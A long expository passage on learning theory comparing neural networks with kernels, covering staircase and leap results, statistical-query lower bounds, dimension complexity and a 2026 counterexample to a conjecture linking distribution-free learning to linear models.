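The learned features also help with other tasks. After training on about d²r examples of one target, the network can learn any new polynomial of degree p in the same directions by refitting only its output weights. This takes about rᵖ examples, a number that does not depend on d. In the example above it is 32, ignoring constants, whereas a kernel learning the new target from scratch would again need dᵖ examples. Refitting the output weights is a linear method on fixed features, so the whole reduction in examples comes from the labels of the earlier task.

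Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*) reduce the number of examples from about d² to about d. This is the fewest any method can use, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. They take many steps on the hidden weights instead of one. Each step roughly multiplies these weights by a matrix in which the relevant directions have the largest eigenvalues, so the noise shrinks relative to the signal. Too many steps would turn every hidden unit towards the strongest direction and lose the others, so training of the first layer has to stop after the noise is small enough but before this happens. Their theorem doesn't cover targets in which some directions can be found only after others.

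### Staircases and leaps

The excluded targets include those that best show how gradient descent builds features. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares two functions of three unknown bits of a uniform d-bit input: the parity x₁x₂x₃ and the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Every linear method on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either one. A two-layer network in the mean-field scaling learns the staircase from on the order of d examples, but it cannot learn the parity from that many.

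On the staircase, the term x₁ gives a strong gradient from the start, so the weights on x₁ grow. The derivative σ′ of a hidden unit's activation then depends on x₁, and the unit's gradient for x₂ includes the average of y·x₁·x₂, which is 1 because the target contains the term x₁x₂. Once the weights on x₂ have grown, the term x₁x₂x₃ makes the weights on x₃ grow in the same way. With the parity alone, all three weights must grow together from random values of about 1/√d. The gradient for each is proportional to the product of the other two, which is initially about 1/d.

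A function has the merged-staircase property if its products of bits can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network in this scaling can learn a function from order d examples only if the function has this property. The property is also sufficient, except for certain special choices of coefficients, such as some symmetric ones. If the number of bits in the staircase grows slowly with d, the network needs polynomially many examples, while every linear method needs more than any polynomial number.

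For other functions, Abbe and colleagues define the leap as the largest number of new bits that any product adds, in the order that makes this number smallest. A parity of k bits has leap k and a staircase has leap 1. They conjecture that online SGD, which uses a fresh example at every step, needs about d^(leap−1) steps on an ordinary network, or about d if the leap is 1. The exponents for functions of six bits show how much the lower terms help:

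| Target | Leap | Examples for kernels | Examples for online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d |

When the target has no lower-degree terms, the network saves a single factor of d. The large savings come from targets on which a kernel can also make some progress with few examples. On the full staircase, for instance, a linear predictor explains one sixth of the variance.

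Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for nested products with Gaussian inputs, where the leap counts each new coordinate by its degree. The algorithm in their proof trains the layers separately and limits the size of the weights. They also ran ordinary SGD on 100-bit inputs, with a target whose four products contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. Learning the first product took roughly d steps, the next two took about d³ each, and the last took about d⁴, as the conjecture predicts for a leap of five.

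Even very small networks can be targets of this kind. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that the sum of two ReLU neurons has leap 2, although a single ReLU neuron has leap 1. Training first uses a linear signal to find the direction midway between the two neurons, and only later finds the direction that separates them.

The staircase results of 2022 and 2023 concern functions of a few bits. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) extends the idea to functions of all d bits. The target in its main example contains products of two bits, products of four bits formed by multiplying pairs of these, and so on up to the product of all d. A network with about log₂ d layers learns each level by combining features from the level below, without searching all possible products. Networks of any constant depth, with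 smooth activations and moderate weights, cannot approximate the target well. The training method updates one coordinate at a time, layer by layer, and is further from ordinary SGD than the methods in the earlier work.

The leap also does not limit every way of training a network. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which reusing examples or transforming the labels removes the difficulty of a high leap for many Gaussian targets. For example, the degree-10 Hermite polynomial is uncorrelated with every quadratic function, but its square is correlated with some, so a learner that responds to y² can find the direction from second-order information. Squaring the labels doesn't help with parities, because their labels are ±1 and y² is always 1.

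### Targets that defeat gradient descent too

The theorem on zero initial output also turns lower bounds for kernels into lower bounds for networks. If gradient descent with m examples per step learns every parity in a class of size M, the NTK must have an edge of order 1/m on each of them. By the counting argument, the NTK of a network with p weights has an average edge of at most about p/(2M), so m must be at least of order M/p. For the class of all parities of 100 uniform bits and a network with a million weights, M/p is about 10²⁴. Starting from a non-zero output does not help, because the input distribution is fixed and Malach and colleagues' result for that case applies. Gaussian elimination learns these parities easily, but kernels and noise-tolerant gradient descent both fail on them.

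Some neural networks are equally hard to learn. In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) consider Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels from a network with one hidden layer of m units. They choose a set S of k = log₂ m coordinates and give the network one hidden unit for each pattern of k signs. Each unit's output weight is the product of its signs. Flipping the sign of any coordinate in S therefore flips the sign of the network's output. Networks with different sets are orthogonal, because flipping some coordinate changes the sign of one network's output and doesn't affect the other's.

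With 100 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, there are about 17 trillion of these networks. Goel and colleagues prove that, whatever network the learner trains, gradient descent on the squared loss needs either more steps than any polynomial in d or gradients more accurate than any inverse polynomial in d, once m grows with d. Because the networks are orthogonal, they are also hard for fixed kernels, so the class does not separate neural networks from kernels. This hardness also explains why positive results often assume that the hidden weight vectors are nearly orthogonal or that the output weights are positive.

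These hardness results cover gradient descent with adversarial errors but not SGD on single examples. Goel and colleagues note that an unconditional lower bound for SGD on arbitrary networks would prove P ≠ NP, because specially built networks can make SGD carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm.

The difference between adversarial and random errors can matter a great deal. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, consider the d functions that each return one input bit. Kamath and colleagues showed that kernels need on the order of d examples for this class. SGD on a simple, sparsely connected two-layer network finds the bit in about log d steps, even though a bound based on adversarial errors predicts that SGD also needs polynomially many examples.

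Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove lower bounds for plain SGD with its real sampling noise. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to a hidden weight vector. If the average gradient is tiny, the weights move almost like a random walk, and their alignment with any particular direction stays around 1/√d.

They apply this to the target sin(⟨u, x⟩), a continuous relative of parity, with Gaussian inputs and an unknown vector u of length √d. With a small step size and a simplified loss equal to minus the product of prediction and label, a two-layer network of polynomial width makes almost no progress in exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This is true even if its hidden units are sine functions. For targets of fixed scale whose lowest non-constant Hermite term has degree k, plain SGD needs about d^(k−1) examples, or d if k is 1, which agrees with the leap conjecture.

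The bound extends to deep networks if rare, unusually large gradients do not dominate training. The artificial networks that learn parities by SGD violate this condition, because the gradients of some of their neurons vanish during training. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether only such pathological networks violate it.

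## The conjecture that distribution-free learning reduces to a linear model

In most of the results above, gradient descent learns a parity only because biased inputs reveal the relevant bits. A learner that must succeed on every input distribution cannot rely on this bias, because the inputs may be uniform. A network's advantage over fixed features might therefore disappear when its guarantee must hold for every distribution. Theorists use dimension complexity to make this idea precise.

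### Dimension complexity and sign-rank

Ben-David, Eiron and Simon introduced this measure in 2002. For a class H of functions with values ±1, dc(H) is the smallest r for which there is a feature map φ with r features such that every h in H can be written as h(x) = sign⟨w, φ(x)⟩ for all inputs x, where the weight vector w can depend on h. The definition does not depend on the input distribution because a predictor that is correct at every input is correct under every distribution.

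The dimension complexity equals the sign-rank of the table of labels, which has one row for each function and one column for each input. The sign-rank is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs as the table. Multiplying the weight vectors by the r-dimensional feature vectors gives such a matrix, with rank at most r.

The four parities of two bits (the constant 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂) have dimension complexity 3. Three features are enough if the input (+1,+1) has the feature vector (1,1,1), and (+1,−1), (−1,+1) and (−1,−1) have the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The weights (3,−1,−1) then produce the scores 1, 3, −1 and −1, whose signs match x₁. The weights (−1,3,−1) give x₂, (−1,−1,3) give x₁x₂, and (1,1,1) give the constant. Two features are too few because representing the constant requires all four feature vectors to lie in one half-plane. A line through the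 origin can then split them into two pairs in only one way, but x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ require three different splits.

Matching the exact values ±1 would take four features, so using only the signs saves one. The saving is limited for longer inputs, because Forster proved that the sign-rank of an N × N matrix of signs is at least N divided by the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. For the parities of d bits, N is 2ᵈ and the rows are orthogonal with length √N, so that factor is √N and the dimension complexity is at least 2^(d/2), or about 34 million for 50 bits. Forster's theorem limits classification, unlike the counting argument for squared error, but only if the predictor has to be right on every input.

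Margin complexity measures the length of the weights instead of the number of features. It is the smallest R for which some feature map φ, with feature vectors of length at most 1, gives every target h a weight vector w of length at most R such that h(x)⟨w, φ(x)⟩ ≥ 1 at every input x. Kamath and colleagues recall a classic result that, for finite classes, dc(H) is at most a constant times R² times the logarithm of the number of function-input pairs. The proof uses a random projection, as in the earlier bound for limited weights, with enough coordinates to preserve the sign of every ⟨w, φ(x)⟩.

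The margin complexity of parities is exactly 2^(d/2). A kernel achieves this if its features are all the parities, each divided by 2^(d/2). The calculation used earlier for bounded weights shows that no kernel can do better. The average of h(x)φ(x) over uniform inputs has a typical length of at most 2^(−d/2), and the weight vector for h must have an inner product of at least 1 with this average, so some weight vector must have length at least 2^(d/2).

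### Statistical queries

A class can have large dimension complexity and still be easy for some algorithms. Parities are an example, since Gaussian elimination learns them on every input distribution: any parity that fits enough noise-free examples has a small error. A conjecture about networks therefore has to exclude such methods, usually by restricting algorithms to the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced.

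An SQ learner submits a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns any number within τ of the average of q over the labelled data. The learner never sees individual examples, but it can choose each query based on earlier answers. Its guarantee must hold for any errors within the tolerance.

In the earlier example of a 3-bit parity on biased bits, the query q(x, y) = x₇y has a true average of 1/4 if the seventh bit is relevant and 1/16 if it is not. With τ = 0.05, the oracle's answer is at least 0.20 if the bit is relevant and at most about 0.11 if it is not, so d such queries, one per bit, find the parity. On uniform bits, both averages are zero and the oracle can answer 0 every time.

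More elaborate queries do little better on uniform bits. Any query can be written as q₀(x) + y·q₁(x), where only the second term involves the label. By Bessel's inequality, at most 1/τ² parities correlate with q₁ by more than τ in absolute value. For all the others, the oracle can return the average of q₀, which does not depend on the target. Each query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, so a learner needs about 2ᵈτ² queries. For 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is over a billion.

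The ratio m/τ² is also roughly the number of examples the learner would use if it estimated each answer from fresh data, because an average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n.

The model resembles gradient descent because each entry of a gradient is an average over the data. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) describes gradient descent in terms of queries, where the query functions are derivatives of the loss. Training a network with S weights for T steps takes TS queries.

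*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) uses an exact version of this correspondence, which Abbe and others proved in 2021. Suppose each step averages the gradient over b examples, clips its entries to between −1 and 1, and rounds them to multiples of c. If bc² is at least a constant times log(TS/δ), an SQ learner with TS queries of tolerance c/8 can match the network's error to within δ. For a billion queries, δ = 0.01 and c = 0.01, this condition requires a batch of about 250,000 examples, ignoring the constant.

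The correspondence fails when gradients are much more precise. If c is below 1/(8b), the specially built networks that simulate Gaussian elimination can learn parities on every distribution. For a batch of 1,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.0001, and ordinary computer arithmetic is far more precise than that. The SQ model can also be too pessimistic, as Barzilai and Shamir's example of single-bit functions showed. Barzilai calls the link between SQ learning and SGD heuristic for this reason, while *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions* (2024) defends the model as a useful guideline despite its worst-case errors.

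### The two questions

Feldman and colleagues put their open problem in two exact forms, one for SQ learners and one for networks. Both concern learners with an expected error below 1/4 on every input distribution and every target in H:

- If an SQ learner achieves this with m queries of tolerance τ, is dc(H) at most C·m/τ² for some universal constant C?
- If SGD achieves this on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters in T steps, is dc(H) at most C·TS?

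Both bounds are demanding because they allow only a constant factor over the learner's own resources and require an exact representation even though the learner can be wrong almost a quarter of the time. Both turned out to be false in autumn 2026, but there were good reasons to expect them to hold.

### Why a yes was plausible

The exactness requirement is less strict than it seems. Suppose we have a finite set of inputs, a target h and a fixed list of r features. If, on every input distribution, at least one feature has a nonzero correlation with h, then some weighted sum of the features has the same sign as h at every input.

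This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, applied to a game in which one player picks an input x and the other picks a function g that is either a feature or the negative of one. The second player scores h(x)g(x). By assumption, for every distribution over inputs, some g has a positive expected score. The theorem then gives a single distribution over the choices of g whose expected score is positive on every input, and its probabilities give the weights. So if a fixed set of r features contains, for every target and every input distribution, a feature with some small advantage, the dimension complexity is at most r.

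Now consider a deterministic SQ learner that uses only correlational queries, of the form y·g(x). If the oracle always answers 0, the learner queries m fixed functions and outputs a fixed predictor. For any distribution and target, either one of the m functions has a correlation above τ with the target, or the zero answers are valid and the predictor must be accurate, so it correlates with the target. At least one of these m + 1 fixed functions therefore always correlates with the target, so dc(H) is at most m + 1.

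Gradient descent from a zero initial output begins in the same way. For squared loss, its first gradient consists of correlations between the label and the network's S gradient features. As Malach and colleagues showed, the gradient cannot be tiny if training tolerates errors. With fixed initial weights, the minimax argument therefore gives dc(H) ≤ S, which is better than the conjectured bound and does not depend on the number of steps. (Random initial weights require combining several draws, which adds a factor that depends on the tolerance and the size of the class.)

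The argument fails for general queries. A query can include a part q₀(x) that doesn't depend on the label, and the learner can use its average to learn about the input distribution and then choose later queries to suit that distribution. The useful features may therefore differ from one distribution to another, but the minimax argument requires a single list of features for all distributions.

If H is efficiently SQ-learnable, a short list of features does exist for any single distribution. To build it, one chooses as many functions from H as possible whose pairwise correlations all stay below a small threshold. The list contains only polynomially many functions, and every other function in H correlates with at least one of them, since otherwise it could have been added. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) state this as an equivalence in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation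 and Learnability in Neural Networks*: efficient SQ algorithms can learn a class if and only if some kernel class approximates it weakly, meaning slightly better than the zero predictor.

Weak approximation on a fixed distribution does not guarantee accurate learning. If the label is constant on most inputs and a parity on the rest, the constant predictor has a large advantage, but an SQ learner cannot find the parity.

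Malach, Yehudai and colleagues prove a related result for deep networks with uniform inputs. Under technical assumptions, gradient descent makes almost no progress on a target that three-layer networks of bounded width cannot approximate even weakly. It therefore cannot learn a sawtooth with very many peaks, which is consistent with the failed training runs that Ganguli and Constantinescu reported.

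The short lists for separate distributions need not combine into one short list. Patel notes that strong separations were already known for learners that are told the input distribution, citing 2008 work by Sherstov. That work includes classes of N functions on N inputs whose statistical query dimension stays below a constant on every distribution, while their dimension complexity is almost N. But an ordinary statistical query learner has to use queries to learn what it needs to know about the distribution, and nobody had shown that it could do so efficiently enough to beat a linear model.

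### Allowing errors and random features

A linear model can be useful without representing every target exactly. Kamath and colleagues therefore defined versions of dimension complexity that allow a random feature map and an error of ε, averaged over draws of the map. The order in which one chooses the distribution, the features and the target matters a great deal. Karchmer and Malach introduced a further version, described in the last row of the table.

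| Version | Order of choices | What the weights must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Feature map, then target | Correct sign at every input |
| Probabilistic | Random feature map, then distribution and target | Average error at most ε |
| Probabilistic, known distribution | Distribution, then random feature map, then target | Average error at most ε |
| Average probabilistic | Prior over targets, then random feature map, then target and distribution | Average error at most ε on every distribution, for all but a fraction δ of targets |

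In every version, the learner chooses the weights last.

Allowing errors can reduce the number of features exponentially. Kamath and colleagues give a class of 2ⁿ functions on n bits that needs at most about n⁴/ε random features, while an exact map needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) features for some constant c > 0. The functions are decision lists, each of which checks a series of conditions on separate groups of bits and outputs the label attached to the first one that holds. This did not settle the later question about SQ learning, because the theorem bounds the number of features but provides no efficient way to find weights that make few mistakes when no weights are perfect.

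The gap can be even larger if the features can depend on the distribution. For some classes of 2ⁿ functions, an exact map needs a number of features exponential in n, but about 1/ε² features are enough on any known distribution, however large n is. These classes have VC dimension 2, which means that no three inputs can receive all eight combinations of labels. As a result, for any one distribution, we can choose about 1/ε² functions from the class so that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. The chosen functions serve as the features, and a different distribution may need different ones.

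Kamath and colleagues left open whether a gap of this size exists when the random features must work for all distributions.

### From gradient descent to random features

Karchmer and Malach offered the most direct evidence for the conjecture. Their main theorem assumes that mini-batch SGD, with gradients rounded to multiples of c, reaches a squared loss of at most 1/10 on every input distribution and every target in a class. Under this assumption, for any prior distribution over the targets, weighted sums of random features approximate all but a small fraction of the targets well. The number of features is polynomial in TS/c².

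The proof has five steps:

1. The correspondence with statistical queries turns SGD into an SQ learner with TS queries of tolerance c/8.
2. A theorem of Blum and others then bounds the SQ dimension s, here the largest number of targets whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/s on some distribution. It is at most of order TS/c².
3. Two targets f and g drawn from the prior must therefore have some correlation. On any distribution, the average of its square is at least of order 1/s⁸.
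4. A random target g can then serve as a feature for predicting f. Draw one labelled example and flip the sign of g if it disagrees with the label there. On average, the result predicts f slightly better than chance.
5. AdaBoost, a standard method for combining weak predictors, repeatedly gives more weight to the inputs that the current combination gets wrong, and then adds a feature that beats chance on the reweighted distribution. This takes about s¹⁶ rounds, with about s⁸ random draws in each to find a suitable feature.

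Karchmer and Malach derive the third step from results in communication complexity, which studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function. A direct argument also works. Among any s + 1 targets, some pair has a correlation above 1/(s + 1), so a random pair has such a correlation with probability at least 2/(s(s + 1)). The average squared correlation is therefore at least of order 1/s⁴, a better bound than the one they use.

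The final number of features is of order s^24.01. For a network with 1,000 weights, 1,000 steps and c = 0.1, TS/c² is 10⁸ and the bound is about 10¹⁹², which is too many random features to replace the network in practice. Karchmer and Malach also prefer to read the theorem as a limit on distribution-free learning. In their view, gradient descent gets much of its power from favourable input distributions, as the example of biased parities suggests.

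### A problem with the order of quantifiers

The theorem fixes the random features before the target and the input distribution, as in the last row of the table. The proof does not justify this order. It fixes a distribution and shows that most targets have useful random features on it, but the exceptional targets can differ between distributions. Boosting makes the problem worse because its reweighted distributions depend on the target's labels.

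A simple class shows how the random features in the proof can fail. Take N inputs, and let each function be +1 at one input and −1 at all others. On a uniform distribution, any two of these functions agree almost everywhere, so a random one is an excellent feature. But every f also has a bad distribution, which puts half of the probability on the input where f is +1 and spreads the rest evenly. A random g is almost always wrong at that input and right nearly everywhere else, so its error is almost exactly ½. Only the features in the proof fail, because if we number the inputs and let t be the input's number, the three features 1, t and t² represent the class exactly.

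A harder class contradicts the bound in terms of s. In a finite projective plane with N points and N lines, each line contains about √N points, and any two distinct lines share exactly one point. The class has one function for each line, equal to +1 on a random half of the line's points and −1 everywhere else. Any two of these functions are both +1 on at most one input, and Karchmer and Malach cite a theorem of Sherstov showing that classes of this kind have constant SQ dimension.

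Each function's test distribution is uniform over its own line. The labels amount to about N^1.5 independent coin flips. With r fixed features, the N weight vectors can produce only 2^O(rN log N) different tables of signs. To get most labels right for most functions, r must therefore be at least of order √N/log N, however small s is. The same bound holds for random features, because if they succeeded on average, some single draw would succeed too.

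The bound of s^24.01 therefore cannot hold with the quantifiers in the stated order, so the proof of the main theorem for SGD fails. The example does not refute the theorem itself, because these random functions have no short description and there is no reason to think that a network of moderate size could learn them. The steps before boosting still support the weaker conclusion that, on any distribution fixed in advance and for most targets, a random feature predicts the target slightly better than chance with probability at least order 1/s⁸. This is close to what Malach, Yehudai and colleagues had already proved, and it leaves open whether one set of features can work for all distributions.

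### Special cases from an AI system

In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that formulates and proves theorems in learning theory. They ran it on nine problems from COLT 2026, including both questions from Feldman and colleagues. Its results matched the full scope of two problems, but covered only special cases of the Feldman questions.

For networks, one theorem proves a stronger bound than the conjectured one, that dc(H) is at most the number n of input bits. It assumes a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, targets that change sign when every input bit does, and an error below 1/(2(n + 1)), which is about 0.5% for 100 bits. These assumptions remove most of the network's nonlinearity. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference between the network's outputs at x and −x is a linear function of x. If no linear function matched the target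 everywhere, there would be a set of at most n + 1 inputs on which none matched it. On a uniform distribution over those inputs and their opposites, the network would get at least one wrong, so its error would exceed the permitted level.

Another theorem allows any fixed number of layers L, again without bias terms. It requires that, with high probability over the initial weights, no hidden unit can switch on or off for any input during training. The network is then a weighted sum of at most S^L fixed features, one for each path from an input to the output. Its conclusion is about the probabilistic version of dimension complexity. Since fixed switching patterns prevent most feature learning, the theorem has little bearing on networks that depart from the kernel regime.

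For SQ learners, the system averaged the learner's final predictor over its internal randomness and considered every possible sequence of oracle answers. It assumed that all the resulting functions lie in a space whose dimension is polynomial in m/τ². An error below 1/4 and the minimax argument then give an exact representation in that space. But this assumes that a common set of features exists, which is what the argument needed to prove. A learner that adapts its queries to the input distribution may produce predictors that don't all lie in any such space.

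## The 2026 counterexample: a class that networks learn on every input distribution

A learner that adapts to the input distribution can beat every linear model on fixed features. In September 2026, Patel described a class that an SQ learner can learn on every input distribution with complexity far below the class's dimension complexity. In October, Barzilai proved that gradient-based training of a two-layer ReLU network learns the same class with similar complexity. These results refute the conjecture for SQ learners and, with some qualifications, for neural networks.

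### An OR of ANDs on separate blocks

The input has m³ bits, in m blocks of m² bits each. A literal is a bit or its negation. Each target has one AND of literals per block and joins the m ANDs with an OR, so its value is +1 if at least one AND is true and −1 otherwise. The blocks are the same for every target, so a learner can use them and has to learn only the choice of literals.

For m = 2, there are two blocks of four bits, and one target is

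(x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₆ AND x₇ AND x₈).

Its value is +1 on the input 1100 0000, where the first AND is true, and on 1010 0111, where the second is true. On 0010 0110 both are false, so the value is −1. Each bit of a block can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, which gives 81 ANDs per block and 6,561 formulas in total. (An AND with no literals is always true.)

In general there are 3^(m³) formulas, so a brute-force search for one that fits the data needs only about m³/ε examples to reach error ε. But the search takes an enormous amount of time, so the difficulty is computational, as it is with parities.

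### Why fixed features need exponential size

The lower bound comes from a theorem Razborov and Sherstov published in 2010. Their function takes two strings, x and y, each with m³ bits divided into blocks. It is true if every block has at least one position where both strings contain a 1. They proved that the table of its values, with a row for each y and a column for each x, has sign-rank 2^(Ω(m)), meaning at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

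Reversing the signs of any row in this table gives a function in Patel's class. The reversed function is true if some block has no position where both strings contain a 1. For a fixed y, this means x is 0 wherever y is 1 in that block, which is an AND of negated bits. If the block of y is 1010, for example, the AND is NOT x₁ AND NOT x₃. Any feature map that represents the whole class with r features therefore gives a matrix of rank at most r with the same signs as the reversed table. Reversing all the signs does not change the sign-rank, so r is at least 2^(Ω(m)).

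Forster's theorem alone would not give this bound, because the table is almost constant. For m = 10, the chance that two random strings share no 1 in a given block of 100 bits is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Razborov and Sherstov had to give more weight to the rare, informative entries.

Razborov and Sherstov found suitable weights by studying polynomials. If no polynomial of degree below t has the same sign as a function at every input, then on some input distribution the function has zero correlation with all such polynomials. As *Sign-Rank Can Increase Under Intersection* (2019) recounts, they constructed such a distribution for a certain OR of ANDs and made it "smooth", which roughly means that few inputs have a tiny probability. A smooth distribution for one function implies a large sign-rank for the table of a related one. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank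 of AC^0* (2019) notes that the theorem solved a 22-year-old problem, and proves larger bounds for circuits with more layers. But a separation also needs a class that some learner can learn, and an OR of ANDs is simple enough for that.

The exponent m is correct up to logarithmic factors. A polynomial of degree about m·log m can approximate an AND of m² bits to within 1/(3m) at every input. Adding the m polynomials and subtracting ½ gives a value of at most −1/6 if every AND is false and at least 1/6 if one is true. Products of up to about m·log m bits from the same block are therefore enough features to represent the class exactly, and there are about 2^m of them, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. To beat fixed features on this class, a learner needs an exponent that grows more slowly than m.

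### Learning one block at a time

Patel's learner treats each block as a separate problem with noisy labels. For any one block, the label equals that block's AND, except that other blocks sometimes turn a −1 into +1. This noise is not random and can depend on the block's own bits, so the learner must be agnostic, meaning that it assumes nothing about the labels and looks for a predictor nearly as good as the best AND.

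Either a constant predictor or the AND of a single block always beats chance by at least 1/(10m). For example, suppose m = 10 and neither constant predictor is right on more than 51% of inputs, so each label occurs at least 49% of the time. Every input labelled +1 makes at least one of the ten ANDs true, so some AND is true on at least 4.9% of all inputs. That AND is right on all of these inputs and on every input labelled −1, where all the ANDs are false, so it is right at least 53.9% of the time.

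An agnostic learner that does only about 1/(100m) worse than the best AND function keeps most of this advantage. Boosting then combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one in a number of rounds polynomial in m. This step relies on distribution-free learning because the weak learner must succeed on every reweighted distribution.

The running time therefore depends on how quickly an agnostic learner can handle an AND of n bits, where n = m² for one block. The older method, which fits a polynomial of degree about √n, takes time 2^√n up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a block this is 2^m, no better than fixed features. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) reduced the exponent to n^(1/3), which is m^(2/3) for a block.

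They state their method for an OR of bits, which is equivalent because negating an AND gives an OR of negated literals. The SQ version chooses a cutoff r and repeatedly makes one of two guesses:

- Some bit in the OR equals 1 on at least a fraction r/n of the remaining inputs. The learner guesses which bit it is, predicts 1 on those inputs and sets them aside.
- No bit in the OR is that common. The learner then ignores every common bit. The other bits contain at most r ones per input on average, so at least half of the remaining inputs have at most 2r. On these inputs a polynomial of degree about √r can approximate the OR, so the learner fits one and sets them aside.

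Either guess removes at least a fraction r/n of the remaining inputs, so about n/r correct guesses in a row are enough. Each guess is right with probability of order 1/n, so the learner has to try about n^(n/r) sequences. Fitting the polynomials takes about n^√r steps. The exponents n/r and √r are equal when r = n^(2/3), which makes both n^(1/3).

To find the common bits, the learner measures how often each bit is 1, without using the labels. The minimax argument for the conjecture failed for queries of this kind, but it still applies to deterministic learners that use only correlational queries, so they need 2^(Ω(m)) queries to learn Patel's class, whatever their tolerance. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out a similar gap for a single AND, where correlational learners need an exponent of order √n. If the learner knows the input distribution, the two kinds of query are equally powerful,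 so the difference appears only in distribution-free learning.

### From exponential to polynomial cost

For the whole class, Patel's learner needs about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries with a tolerance of about 2^(−m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponents. The dimension complexity is 2^(Ω(m)), so the conjectured bound for SQ learners fails for every choice of universal constant. But the number of queries and the inverse of the tolerance both grow faster than any polynomial in the number of input bits, so the learner is not yet efficient in the usual sense.

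Patel makes the learner efficient by adding input bits that the targets ignore. Suppose the input has N bits and the targets use only about (log N)^4.5 of them. Then m is about (log N)^1.5 and m^(2/3) is about log N, so the learner's running time is polynomial in N once m is reduced slightly to absorb the logarithmic factors. The dimension complexity is still roughly N^√(log N), which grows faster than any polynomial. With logarithms to base 2, the input has enough bits for this construction only if N is at least about a million, where √(log N) is about 4.5.

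### Barzilai's network

Barzilai trained a neural network on the same class, because an SQ learner with boosting is not one. The network has J hidden neurons for each block, and each neuron receives only that block's bits and their negations. Exactly m² of these 2m² literals are true on any input. The output is a weighted sum of all the neurons plus a constant. The hidden weights start very small, and the hidden biases are spread evenly between −2m² and 2m².

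Training has two stages:

1. The hidden layer takes one step, using a batch of about (m/ε)⁴ examples. To compute the gradient, the algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise to every hidden bias for every example, and then discards the noise. Each weight and bias moves by exactly 1 in the direction that reduces the loss, however small its gradient is, and stays where it is if the gradient is zero.
2. The hidden layer is then fixed, and SGD trains the output weights on fresh examples with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)). This is a convex problem.

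### How neurons become counters

A ReLU neuron receives a gradient only from examples on which it is active. Because of the noise, a few neurons are active on only a small set U of examples, all labelled +1. If such a neuron has a positive output weight, the step adds 1 to its weight for every literal that is true in at least one example in U. The weights for all other literals stay near zero.

In the example with m = 2, the AND for the first block is x₁ AND NOT x₃. Suppose U contains two examples whose first blocks are 1100 and 1001. Six of the eight literals are true in at least one of them. The other two, NOT x₁ and x₃, each make the AND false when true. On a new input whose first block is 0010, four literals are true, but only NOT x₂ and NOT x₄ have weight 1, so the weighted sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron's input is thus a constant minus the number of unsatisfied literals in the AND.

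This resembles a textbook method for learning a single AND, which starts with all the literals and deletes any that are false in a positive example. With an OR of several ANDs, a positive label doesn't reveal which AND was true, so the learner doesn't know which examples to use for a given block. The network avoids this problem by being so wide that, for every small set of positive examples, some of its neurons respond to exactly that set.

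The neuron's list contains the literals that are false throughout U, so a small U may leave too many literals on it. If U contained only 1100, the list would be NOT x₁, NOT x₂, x₃ and x₄. The block 1001 satisfies the AND, but two of its true literals, NOT x₂ and x₄, are on that list. The proof therefore builds U greedily for each block, starting with all 2m² literals on the list. Whenever an example in the batch satisfies the AND but has more than r true literals on the list, the proof adds it to U and removes those literals from the list. Each addition removes more than r literals, so U has fewer than 2m²/r examples. The batch is large enough that, on any input distribution, nearly all new inputs that satisfy the AND have at most r true literals on the final list.

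### A cutoff and a polynomial

The network can now approximate each AND by treating two cases separately. If an input has more than r true literals on the list, the AND is almost certainly false, so the approximation is 0. Otherwise at most r of the AND's literals are unsatisfied, because all the literals that can violate it are on the list. A polynomial in the number of unsatisfied literals then only has to equal 1 when that number is 0 and be close to 0 when it is from 1 to r.

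The cutoff reduces the degree of this polynomial. For m = 100, a block has 10,000 bits, and r = m^(4/3) is about 464. With the Chebyshev polynomials that Barzilai adapts from Diakonikolas and colleagues, an accuracy of 0.01 requires degree 58 for counts up to 464 and degree 265 for counts up to 10,000.

The required width depends on r in two ways. Having neurons for the right set U multiplies the width by the batch size raised to a power of order m²/r, and representing the polynomial requires a width exponential in about √r. A larger r makes U smaller but raises the polynomial's degree. The exponents m²/r and √r are equal when r = m^(4/3), where both are m^(2/3). For m = 1,000, r is 10,000 and both exponents are 100.

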